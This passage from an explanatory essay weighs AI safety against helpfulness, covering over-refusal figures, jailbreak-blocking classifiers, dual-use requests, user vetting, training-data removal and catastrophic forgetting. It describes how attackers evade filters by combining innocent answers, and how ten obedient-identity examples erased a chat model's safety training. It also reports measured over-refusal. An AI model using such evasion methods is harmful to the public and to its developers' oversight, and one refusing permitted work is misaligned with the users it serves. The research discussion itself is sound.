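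Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, a later model trained with safe completions. Three to five people judged each pair of responses to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model wrote which response.

| Models compared | Measure | Refusal training | Safe completion |
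|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of one model | Responses judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Two versions of one model | Response judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Responses judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Response judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The first pair is much better evidence about the method, because GPT-5 Thinking also differs from o3 in its architecture, data and general ability. The new version was clearly more helpful and at least about as safe, so refusal training had been reducing helpfulness unnecessarily.

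The definitions had changed here too. OpenAI's policy used to ban anything close to advice on wrongdoing, but now banned only responses that would make harm materially easier. In the automatic grading, a bare refusal got the lowest of four marks for helpfulness, while a refusal with concrete alternatives could get the second highest. The new version gained more than one mark on malicious prompts, which shows mainly that its refusals were more informative. But the human judges, who never saw OpenAI's policy, also preferred the new version, so the new definitions can't explain the whole improvement.

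The gain wasn't uniform either. On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the automatic grader found slightly more unsafe responses from the new version than from the old one. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe, because the new version's unsafe responses were generally less harmful.

Other researchers have tried to improve refusals without changing which requests a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model as it generates a response so that its refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives.

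### Filters around the model

Developers can also leave the assistant unchanged and put a filter around it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a filter that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get around a model's safeguards. They were most worried about a single jailbreak that would draw out detailed answers to most questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

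The researchers wrote lists of forbidden and permitted subjects, then had a language model generate examples of both. They used the examples to train two classifiers. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the output as the assistant writes it and can stop the response partway through. The researchers included permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, to limit over-refusal.

A first prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but it refused far more requests than later versions. An improved system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the assistant alone. It raised the share of refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation.

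Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned the system. One classifier reads the output together with the input, which exposes harmful answers that look innocent on their own. A first check that uses little compute covers every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Because the first check doesn't refuse anything itself, it can be very sensitive without annoying users. In the final version, this check reads the assistant's internal activity, which adds almost no compute because the assistant has already produced that activity.

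The table gives computation relative to the older system. A serious weakness here means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Relative computation | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for input and output | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
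| Two-step check | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final version beat the older system on all three measures. It adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the assistant, compared with roughly 23.7% for the older system.

The other two improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their own version of the older system had a rate of only 0.073%, which is a fairer baseline for judging the redesign. The final weakness rate is based on one discovery in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, one would expect about four discoveries, and there would be one or none by chance about 12% of the time. This rough calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they were not.

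An average over all traffic can also hide a high refusal rate for a few people. If 1% of requests concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals were among them, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing 5% of those requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that the check on internal activity flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

### The release pause of 2026

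Anthropic's filters have improved, but the company still worries about them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse a model depends on which safeguards its developers build and how they test them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

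The pause is compatible with the progress in the table, because a more capable model needs a filter with a lower miss rate. If a filter misses one attack in a thousand, those attacks can do more damage when the model behind it is more capable. Developers can meet a stricter standard by refusing more requests or by building a better filter. Anthropic chose to wait for a better filter, accepting what Leike would call delay before release.

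### Why a better frontier can still slope

A method can improve both measures and still leave a trade-off between them. Suppose, for example, that a detector gives every request a danger score, and the assistant refuses anything above a threshold. The scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The centres of the curves are 2 apart with the old detector and 4 apart with a better one.

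| Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused, old detector | Harmless requests refused, better detector |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 63% | 4.7% |

Switching detectors removes nearly all of the over-refusal at either level of safety, so most of the original loss was incidental. But even with the better detector, raising the level of safety from 95% to 99% means refusing about five times as many harmless requests.

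The real methods show the same pattern. In Constitutional AI, each round of rewriting raised the answers' harmlessness scores and lowered their helpfulness scores. When the judging model reasoned step by step before comparing answers, the resulting assistant was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. Among Anthropic's filters, the final version used less compute than the two-step check and had a lower measured rate of weaknesses, but it refused more ordinary traffic. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared four common training methods and found that none led on all three of factual accuracy, safety and style.

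The improvements since 2022 show that earlier assistants gave up more helpfulness than their safety required, even after allowing for the changes in definition. Neither these improvements nor the remaining slope shows whether the rest of the loss is avoidable, which depends on why the two curves overlap. If the detector confuses a question about Python with a threat, a better detector can separate them. If a harmless user and a dangerous one send the same words, no detector that sees only those words can tell them apart.

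## Finding the conflict that remains: requests with two uses

No better method can remove the conflict between safety and capability when a request meets two conditions: the same answer would serve a good purpose and a bad one, and the system has no evidence of which purpose the user has. A question about killing a Python process fails the first condition, so refusing it is a mistake.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes "find vulnerabilities in my code" and may want to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it. Experts can't always tell whether such requests are benign. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity experts agreed on labels for 150 requests: 50 benign, 50 high-risk and 50 ambiguous. The ambiguous ones asked for skills that serve both attack and defence, or left out facts such as the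 target or whether the user had permission to test it. Reading more carefully would not supply those facts. The study aimed for equal groups, so it doesn't show how common ambiguous requests are.

### One request, three responses

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 identical requests, and 20 of them come from malicious users. A full answer gives each honest user 1 unit of benefit and lets each malicious user do 30 units of harm. The assistant could also give a partial answer, which has 70% of the benefit and 10% of the harm.

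| Response | Benefit | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer to everyone | 980 | 600 | 380 |
| Partial answer to everyone | 686 | 60 | 626 |
| Full answer to honest users only | 980 | 0 | 980 |

A developer who had considered only full answers and refusals would gain 246 by switching to partial answers, so that part of the loss was incidental. The remaining 354 is harder to recover, because doing so would require either an answer that fully helps honest users without helping malicious ones at all, or some way of knowing who is asking.

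The best response depends on what share of the requests are malicious. Compared with a full answer, a partial answer reduces benefit by 0.3 per honest user and harm by 27 per malicious user. Full answers are therefore best when fewer than about 1.1% of the requests are malicious. Partial answers are best between that point and about 19%, and refusing is best above 19%. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single prompt rarely reveals this share, so developers often have to guess it.

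Now suppose half of the honest users and one of the 20 malicious users can show a professional credential. Full answers to these 491 people yield 490 − 30 = 460. Partial answers to the other 509 yield 343 − 57 = 286. The total rises from 626 to 746, although the assistant's answers are no better than before.

The best response also depends on how severe the harm is. If each malicious use of a full answer did more than 343 units of harm instead of 30, even partial answers would do more harm than good. The developer should then refuse all 1,000 requests unless it could learn something about who sent them.

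### Why the defender's best strategy reveals the attacker's

The theorem by Mattsson and colleagues limits the search for a better answer, because public advice that reveals the defender's best strategy also lets attackers find their own best strategy.

An invented game shows why. An owner can guard either her warehouse or her office, and a burglar picks one to rob. If he picks the guarded building, he fails and she loses nothing. Otherwise she loses 3 at the warehouse or 1 at the office. Her best strategy is to choose at random, guarding the warehouse with probability 3/4 and the office with probability 1/4, which makes her expected loss 3/4 whichever building he picks.

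A burglar who learns this strategy can see that both buildings are equally good replies, so his own best strategy mixes them. Let q be the probability that he picks the warehouse. He needs her expected loss to be the same whichever building she guards:

1 − q = 3q, which gives q = 1/4.

With two buildings, the burglar could have worked this out alone. With thousands of possible moves, the hard part is finding which ones belong in the mixture. If he knows the defender's best strategy, he can identify them and then has only linear equations to solve. Mattsson and colleagues proved that without it, his problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size). Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that parallel processors can't speed up such problems as much as they speed up solving linear equations.

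The difference is small in practice, since ordinary computers can solve quite large games of this kind. It is much larger in another game in the paper. The defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets, and the attacker strikes one target with a strength equal to half the resources' total. Ties favour the defender slightly more at one target than at the other. The attacker's best strategy is to strike the target where ties favour the defender less two-thirds of the time if the resources can be split equally by strength, and half the time if they can't. Nobody knows an efficient way to decide whether an equal split exists for every large set of resources. But the defender's best strategy uses an equal split whenever one exists, so anyone who reads that strategy learns the answer.

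### Facts that help only one side

Mattsson and colleagues describe a game for their second model, in which the players lack facts. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the defender and the attacker each search one place. If only one of them finds the treasure, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2.

Without advice, each player averages 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she averages 3/4, because half the time the attacker searches the wrong place and she keeps everything. If it tells both, they split the treasure and she averages 1/2 again. No other public message would help her, since the game treats the two players identically. The conflict is fundamental given that the AI can't speak to only one of them.

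The game with four equally likely states has a different result, because only the defender's choice affects the payoff in states A and B, and only the attacker's choice affects it in C and D. The table shows the defender's average payoff under three public policies.

| What the AI announces | In A or B | In C or D | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Every state | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
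| Only A and B | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The attacker also hears the AI announce A, but nothing he does in that state matters. When the AI doesn't name a state, he knows the state is C or D but has to guess which.

Advice about a real request can resemble either game, depending on whether it contains something that only the honest person can use. Mattsson and colleagues asked an assistant to advise someone who said they expected insults from a coworker, in a way that would help only if that person was sincere. The assistant suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager, which seems more useful to a target than to a bully. The researchers couldn't tell whether the advice held back something a target needed, or whether a bully could still exploit it. Finding the best policy can be hard even in theory. They cite a proof that computing the best public disclosure is NP-hard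 in a restricted class of security games.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem's definition of help is all or nothing, so it doesn't rule out a partial answer like the one in the invented example.

Harm depends on what the attacker can work out, not on what the defender loses. An owner who guards her warehouse three-quarters of the time has an expected loss of at most 3/4, however much the burglar knows. His knowledge matters more to owners who didn't receive the advice. An owner who always guards the warehouse loses nothing to a naive burglar who always goes there, but loses 3/4 on average to a burglar who uses his best strategy. Public advice can therefore harm people outside the conversation.

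Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because help and harm can be defined precisely in them, not because they think most conflicts are zero-sum. In other games, an AI that tries to help the defender can leave her worse off. In one of their examples, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI, he makes a minor attack and her payoff is 2. An AI on her side would announce when she is strong, which deters him and gives her 3. But when she is weak, the AI's silence reveals it, and he launches a major attack that gives her −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The loss would disappear if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing. An assistant that refuses only some requests may have a similar problem, since a refusal can also reveal information.

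The games also last only one round. A longer conversation might reveal who is asking, though an attacker can behave well for several rounds to get valuable advice later.

Finally, the proof assumes that the attacker can do everything the defender can. It fails if the defender has a secret, such as a key that decrypts advice meant only for her. But the AI would have to know that the key belonged to a defender, so encryption still depends on finding out who is asking.

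### Finding out who is asking

Companies already vet users for cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most such work, but security teams can apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks. The public models block some ordinary secure coding that a better classifier could let through. But a request to exploit a flaw could serve attack or defense, however accurate the classifier is. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a similar shift at OpenAI, from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

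A developer that vets users still needs filters. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) explains that the developer has to authenticate trusted users and monitor what they do, and still has to recognise dual-use requests from everyone else and resist jailbreaks.

This requires users to give up some privacy. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for one such programme, requires extra identification and details of the applicant's professional use, and OpenAI doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse. *BioTIER* (2026), which proposes vetted access for biology, lists some of the reasons: people share or fake credentials, and checking someone's identity doesn't establish their intent. In the invented example, full answers remain the best choice for the vetted group if no more than five malicious users get in alongside the 490 honest users with credentials. With six, partial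 answers would be better.

Honest people without credentials also lose out, and somebody has to decide who qualifies. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. The company objected that such a process should not "become the long-term default", according to Matt O'Brien's Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about the government's "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies early access to the most advanced models.

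An assistant can also learn about a user by asking questions. Mattsson and colleagues suggest asking a person who expects insults from a coworker what has already happened and how it felt. Suppose that 90% of the honest users in the invented example answer convincingly, but only 30% of the malicious ones do. Giving full answers to those who pass and partial answers to the rest yields a total of about 729, compared with 626 without the question. If the malicious users learn to pass 90% of the time as well, their answers no longer help distinguish them from honest users, and the best total returns to 626. The question's value depends on how hard it is to imitate an honest user and on whether the assistant can verify users' answers.

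More reliable signs tend to be more intrusive. Mattsson and colleagues mention timing users' replies, using their past queries and monitoring what they do on other platforms. These could help an assistant recognise an attacker, but every honest user would have to accept the surveillance, including those with good reasons to stay anonymous.

### Harm assembled from innocent answers

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who ask several harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. Each answer can be acceptable on its own, so a filter that checks answers one at a time may not block any of them.

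They measured the damage by how much the answers improved the attacker's ability to pick the right option in multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. If p₀ is the probability that the attacker gives to the correct option beforehand and p₁ the probability afterwards, then

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁/p₀).

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% counts as about 2, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer. On average, combining innocent answers leaked more than a standard jailbreak in all four comparisons, with a statistically significant difference in three. This method also triggered the filters less often. The test shows that filters can miss this kind of leak, but picking an option in a quiz is far easier than building a weapon.

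A developer could respond by limiting the expected leakage of each answer to some amount ε. Glukhov and colleagues analyse a simple way to do this, in which the system returns its real answer with probability t and an empty one otherwise. The formula is

t = ε / (largest expected leakage from any one answer),

or 1 if that is smaller. If the largest leakage is 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, the system answers a tenth of the time, and honest users get a tenth of the value. The limit has to be stricter still if attackers can ask many questions. When the leaks from separate answers simply add up, keeping the total below 0.05 over ten questions means answering 1% of the time.

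Glukhov and colleagues conclude that such defences "inevitably incur a safety-utility trade-off". This is clearly true of the random method whenever t is below 1, but that method is crude because it withholds answers regardless of who is asking or why. Their general theorem limits what an honest user can learn under any method that keeps leakage below ε. The limit is higher when the user's question is less related to the attacker's, or when the answers lead the attacker towards harmless conclusions. It proves a loss only if the user would otherwise have learned more than the limit allows. The conflict is therefore clearest when honest and malicious users want nearly the same knowledge, as in the treasure game.

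### Removing the knowledge

Vetting and filters work only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall the copies. The Chinese company Moonshot AI therefore tried to limit what its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro could do. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general coding skills.

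*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the cuts. The cuts removed 9.5 points, about a sixth of the uncut version's improvement over K3. The company said it wanted to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, and the cuts moved the model from above its rival to below it. But the released model is still far better at hacking than K3.

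Two things probably limited what the cuts removed. Finding a flaw takes much the same skill as writing good code, which Moonshot wanted to keep. And Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so leaving material out of the new training wouldn't erase what K3 had already learned. Defenders who need to find flaws in their own software presumably lost some ability along with the attackers, but how much honest users lost is uncertain. K3.1 Pro did well on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, scoring 65.7% to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, but measuring the loss would require the uncut version's score on the same test.

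Biology may be easier to separate. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch with the same architecture and amount of text. For some models, they first removed documents about dual-use biology. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, and in one version a small classifier then allowed some of the flagged documents back into the last stage of training. The stricter version used only the keywords and removed 8% to 9.4% of documents, depending on the training stage.

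The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics. They did no better than chance on a form of the test that didn't let them compare the possible answers. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. They showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

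Anwar and colleagues warned that removing dangerous knowledge might reduce capabilities more broadly. This controlled comparison is good evidence that it need not do so for factual knowledge in a model of this size (6.9 billion parameters). It is weaker evidence about skills such as hacking, which overlap with useful ones. Filtering also doesn't remove the conflict over the dual-use knowledge itself, because a vaccine researcher who needs those facts can't get them from the filtered model either.

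The filtered models could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. This is a weakness in an open-weight model, since an attacker can add documents or a search tool. For a model that the developer hosts, O'Brien and colleagues suggest using this ability to help trusted users, by connecting the model to a database of dual-use knowledge only when it is working with them. *BioTIER* similarly proposes that developers remove the most dangerous material from the training data altogether and open a second category to verified scientists under institutional oversight. Both proposals would return some of the lost knowledge, but only to honest users whom the developer can identify and trust.

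## Tracing the mechanism: why networks forget

Moonshot tried to keep a skill out of its model, but networks also lose skills that nobody meant to remove, because training on something new can undo what earlier training taught. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. A network may forget because it lacks room for both the old skill and the new one, so any network of that size would lose something. It may also forget because of how its developers trained it, so another method could avoid the loss. The test score drops the same way in both cases, so identifying the cause requires finding out what happened inside the network.

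### Forgetting with two weights

A very small network shows the difference. It has two adjustable numbers, or weights, w₁ and w₂, and its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Task A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), and task B requires an output of 0 for (1, 1). After training on task A, the weights are (1, 0), so the output for task B's input is 1 instead of 0. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Both weights affect task B's output equally, so training on task B lowers both by the same amount and stops at (0.5, −0.5). The network now gives the correct output for task B, but its output for task A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

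That loss was avoidable. The weights (1, −1) fit both tasks, and training could have reached them by lowering only w₂, which has no effect on task A.

Small changes to the example make the loss unavoidable. If task B required an output of 0 for (1, 0), no weights would fit both tasks, because the same input would need two different outputs. A network with only w₁ would also fail, because it couldn't tell (1, 0) from (1, 1). Adding a second weight would fix the second case, but no number of extra weights would fix the first, where the tasks contradict each other.

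### Joint training as a control

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in neural networks in 1989. It is a severe form of the stability-plasticity dilemma, in which a network has to change enough to learn new things but stay stable enough to keep the old ones. According to *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), many people concluded that such networks would inevitably forget.

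The decisive control is to train a network of the same size on the old and new data together. If it learns both tasks, they don't contradict each other and the network has room for both, so the forgetting came from learning them one after the other. In the two-weight example, joint training ends at (1, −1). Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that forgetting doesn't occur when training mixes data from all the tasks, and that single networks had already learned several Atari games this way. If joint training fails, the cause is harder to identify, because the tasks may contradict each other, the network may be too small or the training algorithm may be poor.

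Joint training also doesn't help a developer who no longer has the old data. Suppose the old task had required an output of 0 for the input (0, 1) instead of an output of 1 for the input (1, 0). The starting weights (1, 0) fit that task too, and the new data is unchanged, but the only weights that fit both tasks are now (0, 0) instead of (1, −1). No method that uses only the current weights and the new data can find the right weights in both cases. Gradient descent stops halfway between the two solutions. The developer needs some record of the old task, even if it is much smaller than the original data.

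### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), keeps the old weights and one extra number for each, which measures how much that weight matters to the old task. Training on task B then minimises

L_B + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ is a weight's current value and θᵢ* is its value after task A. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, estimated from how strongly the network's predictions on task A respond to changes in it. The developer chooses λ, the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its value after task A, and pulls harder on the important weights.

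In the two-weight example, the importance is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. The second weight can therefore move freely, and training reaches (1, −1), which solves both tasks. A penalty that holds both weights equally does worse. With λ = 1 and half the squared error as the loss, training stops at (2/3, −1/3), where the outputs are 2/3 on task A and 1/3 on task B. Raising λ improves task A but worsens task B, so the method creates a trade-off between two compatible tasks.

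Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a network to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. An equal penalty on all weights preserved the first task but prevented the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in turn with only a modest rise in errors. On sets of ten Atari games, where human-level play on every game would score 10, agents trained without EWC scored below 1 and never mastered more than one game, while agents trained with it learned several. The EWC agents also stored recent experience from each game and had a few weights specific to each, so they relied on more than the penalty. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC reduces forgetting on shuffled and rotated digits but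 makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

EWC's record of the old task leaves out how weights work together. Suppose the old task required an output of 1 for the input (1, 1), and the network learned the weights (0.5, 0.5). EWC treats both weights as important, although raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves that output unchanged. If a new task requires an output of 0 for the input (1, 0), the weights (0, 1) fit both tasks, but EWC with λ = 1 settles on (0.25, 0.5) and gets both wrong.

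### What a perfect learner has to remember

*Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) proves limits that apply to every method of this kind. The learner receives one task at a time. After each task it can update its weights and whatever information it stores, but it can't go back to data it didn't save. Weights are acceptable for a task if they meet a criterion, such as an average loss below some threshold. An optimal learner's weights must always be acceptable for every task so far, whatever the sequence of tasks. In the two-weight example, the acceptable weights for each task form a line, and the lines cross at (1, −1).

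Knoblauch and colleagues proved that optimal continual learning is in general NP-hard and, under mild conditions, requires what they call perfect memory. The next task isn't known in advance, so the learner has to keep enough information to work out which weights would still suit all the earlier tasks. They argue that this explains why methods that store or recreate old examples tend to work better than penalties such as EWC.

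The theorems make almost no assumptions about how the tasks are related, so they cover even the hardest sequences. Real tasks often resemble each other, which may make them much easier. Success is also defined as all or nothing, so the theorems don't show how much a learner would lose by narrowly missing the criterion on a few tasks. The definition excludes contradictory tasks, because no learner could satisfy them. In the two-weight example, neither memory nor computation is a difficulty, because storing one equation per task gives a perfect memory and finding the right weights means solving two linear equations. The theorems therefore rule out a universal cure for forgetting, but they don't show that a particular network has to forget a noticeable amount.

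### Knowledge that is still there

A network can fail a test of an old skill without having lost the knowledge behind it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then taught it facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

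To find out whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Nothing in the first half reveals the answers in the second, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. The copy from step 150 scored nearly 100%, and the one from the end of training scored 96%. The model still had the facts but had stopped applying them to the old questions, which they call spurious forgetting.

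A similar effect appeared in a chat model's safety training. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut its safety score from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning it on ten refusals then brought the score back to about 99%.

They then compared ways to prevent the loss in the biography experiment. All the versions below scored above 99% on the new people.

| Method | Old data kept | Accuracy on old questions |
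|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 11% |
| EWC | None | 13% |
| Training on old questions written by the model | None | 19% |
| Freezing the bottom layers | None | 44% |
| Training on stored old questions | 20% | 77% |
| Training on stored old questions | 50% | 81% |

Freezing worked better than the other methods that used no old data because the disruption started in the layers nearest the input. Much of the original loss was therefore incidental, even without old data. But 44% is far below the 96% that retraining recovered, so the model contained much more knowledge than any of these methods preserved.

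Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out how facts can become hidden in this way. They trained a model on facts about two groups of invented people, such as their home towns, with each group's answers drawn from a separate list. They then taught it about new people whose answers all came from the second group's list. Accuracy on the first group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on that group, and then slowly declined.

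Questions about different people have similar wording, so the network represents them in similar ways. Early training on the new people pushed all these representations in one direction, towards the second list of answers. This hid the first group's facts but left the differences between them mostly intact. The network also rescales its internal activity to a fixed size (normalisation), so a large shared shift shrinks the part that is specific to each person. Once the model had learned the new people individually, the shift interfered with the new facts too, and further training partly reversed it. Smaller changes to individual facts accumulated and caused the slow decline.

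To test this account, Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared change from the model's outputs. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model, and removed one direction from each weight update. This restored most of the hidden facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit made the model worse at the new facts, but when the edited and unedited models were equally accurate on new facts, the edited one recalled more old facts, so the unedited model was inside the Pareto frontier.

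With longer training, the old facts returned when the new facts were arbitrary, such as random employers for invented people, but stayed hidden when the new facts concerned real products. This may be because a product's type hints at its manufacturer and the shared shift continued to help. However, the two sets of facts also differed in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

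### Learning from the model's own answers

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate answers that someone supplies. In on-policy reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers during training and becomes more likely to give the ones that earn a reward.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning. The tasks were mathematics, science questions and tool use for a small language model, and picking up a can for a robot-control model. The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the Pareto frontiers between skill on the new task and retention of old abilities. At the same level of skill on the new task, RL preserved more of the old abilities.

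They argue that most tasks have many good solutions and that RL finds one close to the original model. For example, a network might have to show whether a pictured digit is even by naming a digit, with any even digit counting as correct if the pictured one is even. For a picture of a 4, the original network gives "4" a probability of 60%, "8" 20% and "7" 20%. The closest solution that is always correct drops "7" and keeps the ratio of the other two, so "4" gets 75% and "8" gets 25%. SFT might instead train the network to answer "8" every time, which is also correct but much further from the original network.

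The researchers measured the distance between the models by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y)),

where p(y) and q(y) are the original and the new model's probabilities for answer y, averaged over prompts from the new task. In an experiment with digits like the one above, this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models it explained 71%.

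A further test gives stronger evidence than these correlations. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to the original network's answers and used them for SFT. The network then forgot even less than with RL, so the extra forgetting under SFT came from the choice of labels. They say they can't yet explain why moving further from the original network's answers on the new task damages old skills.

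*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that RL causes less forgetting. The table gives its results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| New task | Gain with SFT | Loss on other tasks | Gain with RL | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
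| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

On two of the three tasks, RL learned more and forgot less, so the forgetting SFT caused there was not necessary for learning. Many RL methods include a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most cases. The source of the training answers mattered more. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but it caused little or none when the researchers collected new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data.

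The link between distance and forgetting is less well supported. Across their models and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52. When they trained a smaller Llama model on general knowledge, the SFT version that moved further lost 29 points on other tasks, while the one that stayed closer lost 35. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset. On another, it found mostly negative correlations between distance and the loss of instruction-following. Each of these correlations was based on just six results. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives extra forgetting in a related training method from the same link, which it assumes without testing.

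SFT may also cause forgetting because it teaches more than the task. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier and shows that even correct examples can disrupt old predictions if training also copies their style. RL avoids this in the same model because it does not favor one correct style over another.

### Longer sequences of tasks

In most of these experiments, a model learned one new task. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, on five tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose recent datasets because a model may already know older ones from pretraining, which would make forgetting look milder. These are the average accuracies over the five tasks.

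| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| RL (GSPO) | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| RL with a penalty on distance (GRPO) | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| RL with protected weights (CPO) | 69.7% | 67.3% |

The model had no chance to forget the fifth task, so all the losses were on the first four, where SFT lost an average of 28 points, GSPO 18 and CPO 3. RL still caused less forgetting than SFT, but it clearly didn't prevent it.

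Luo and colleagues think the usual penalty fails because it measures distance on the wrong prompts. It keeps the model's answers stable on the new task, whereas forgetting depends on how they change on old tasks. They proved that

loss on an old task ≤ B × √(H × D/2),

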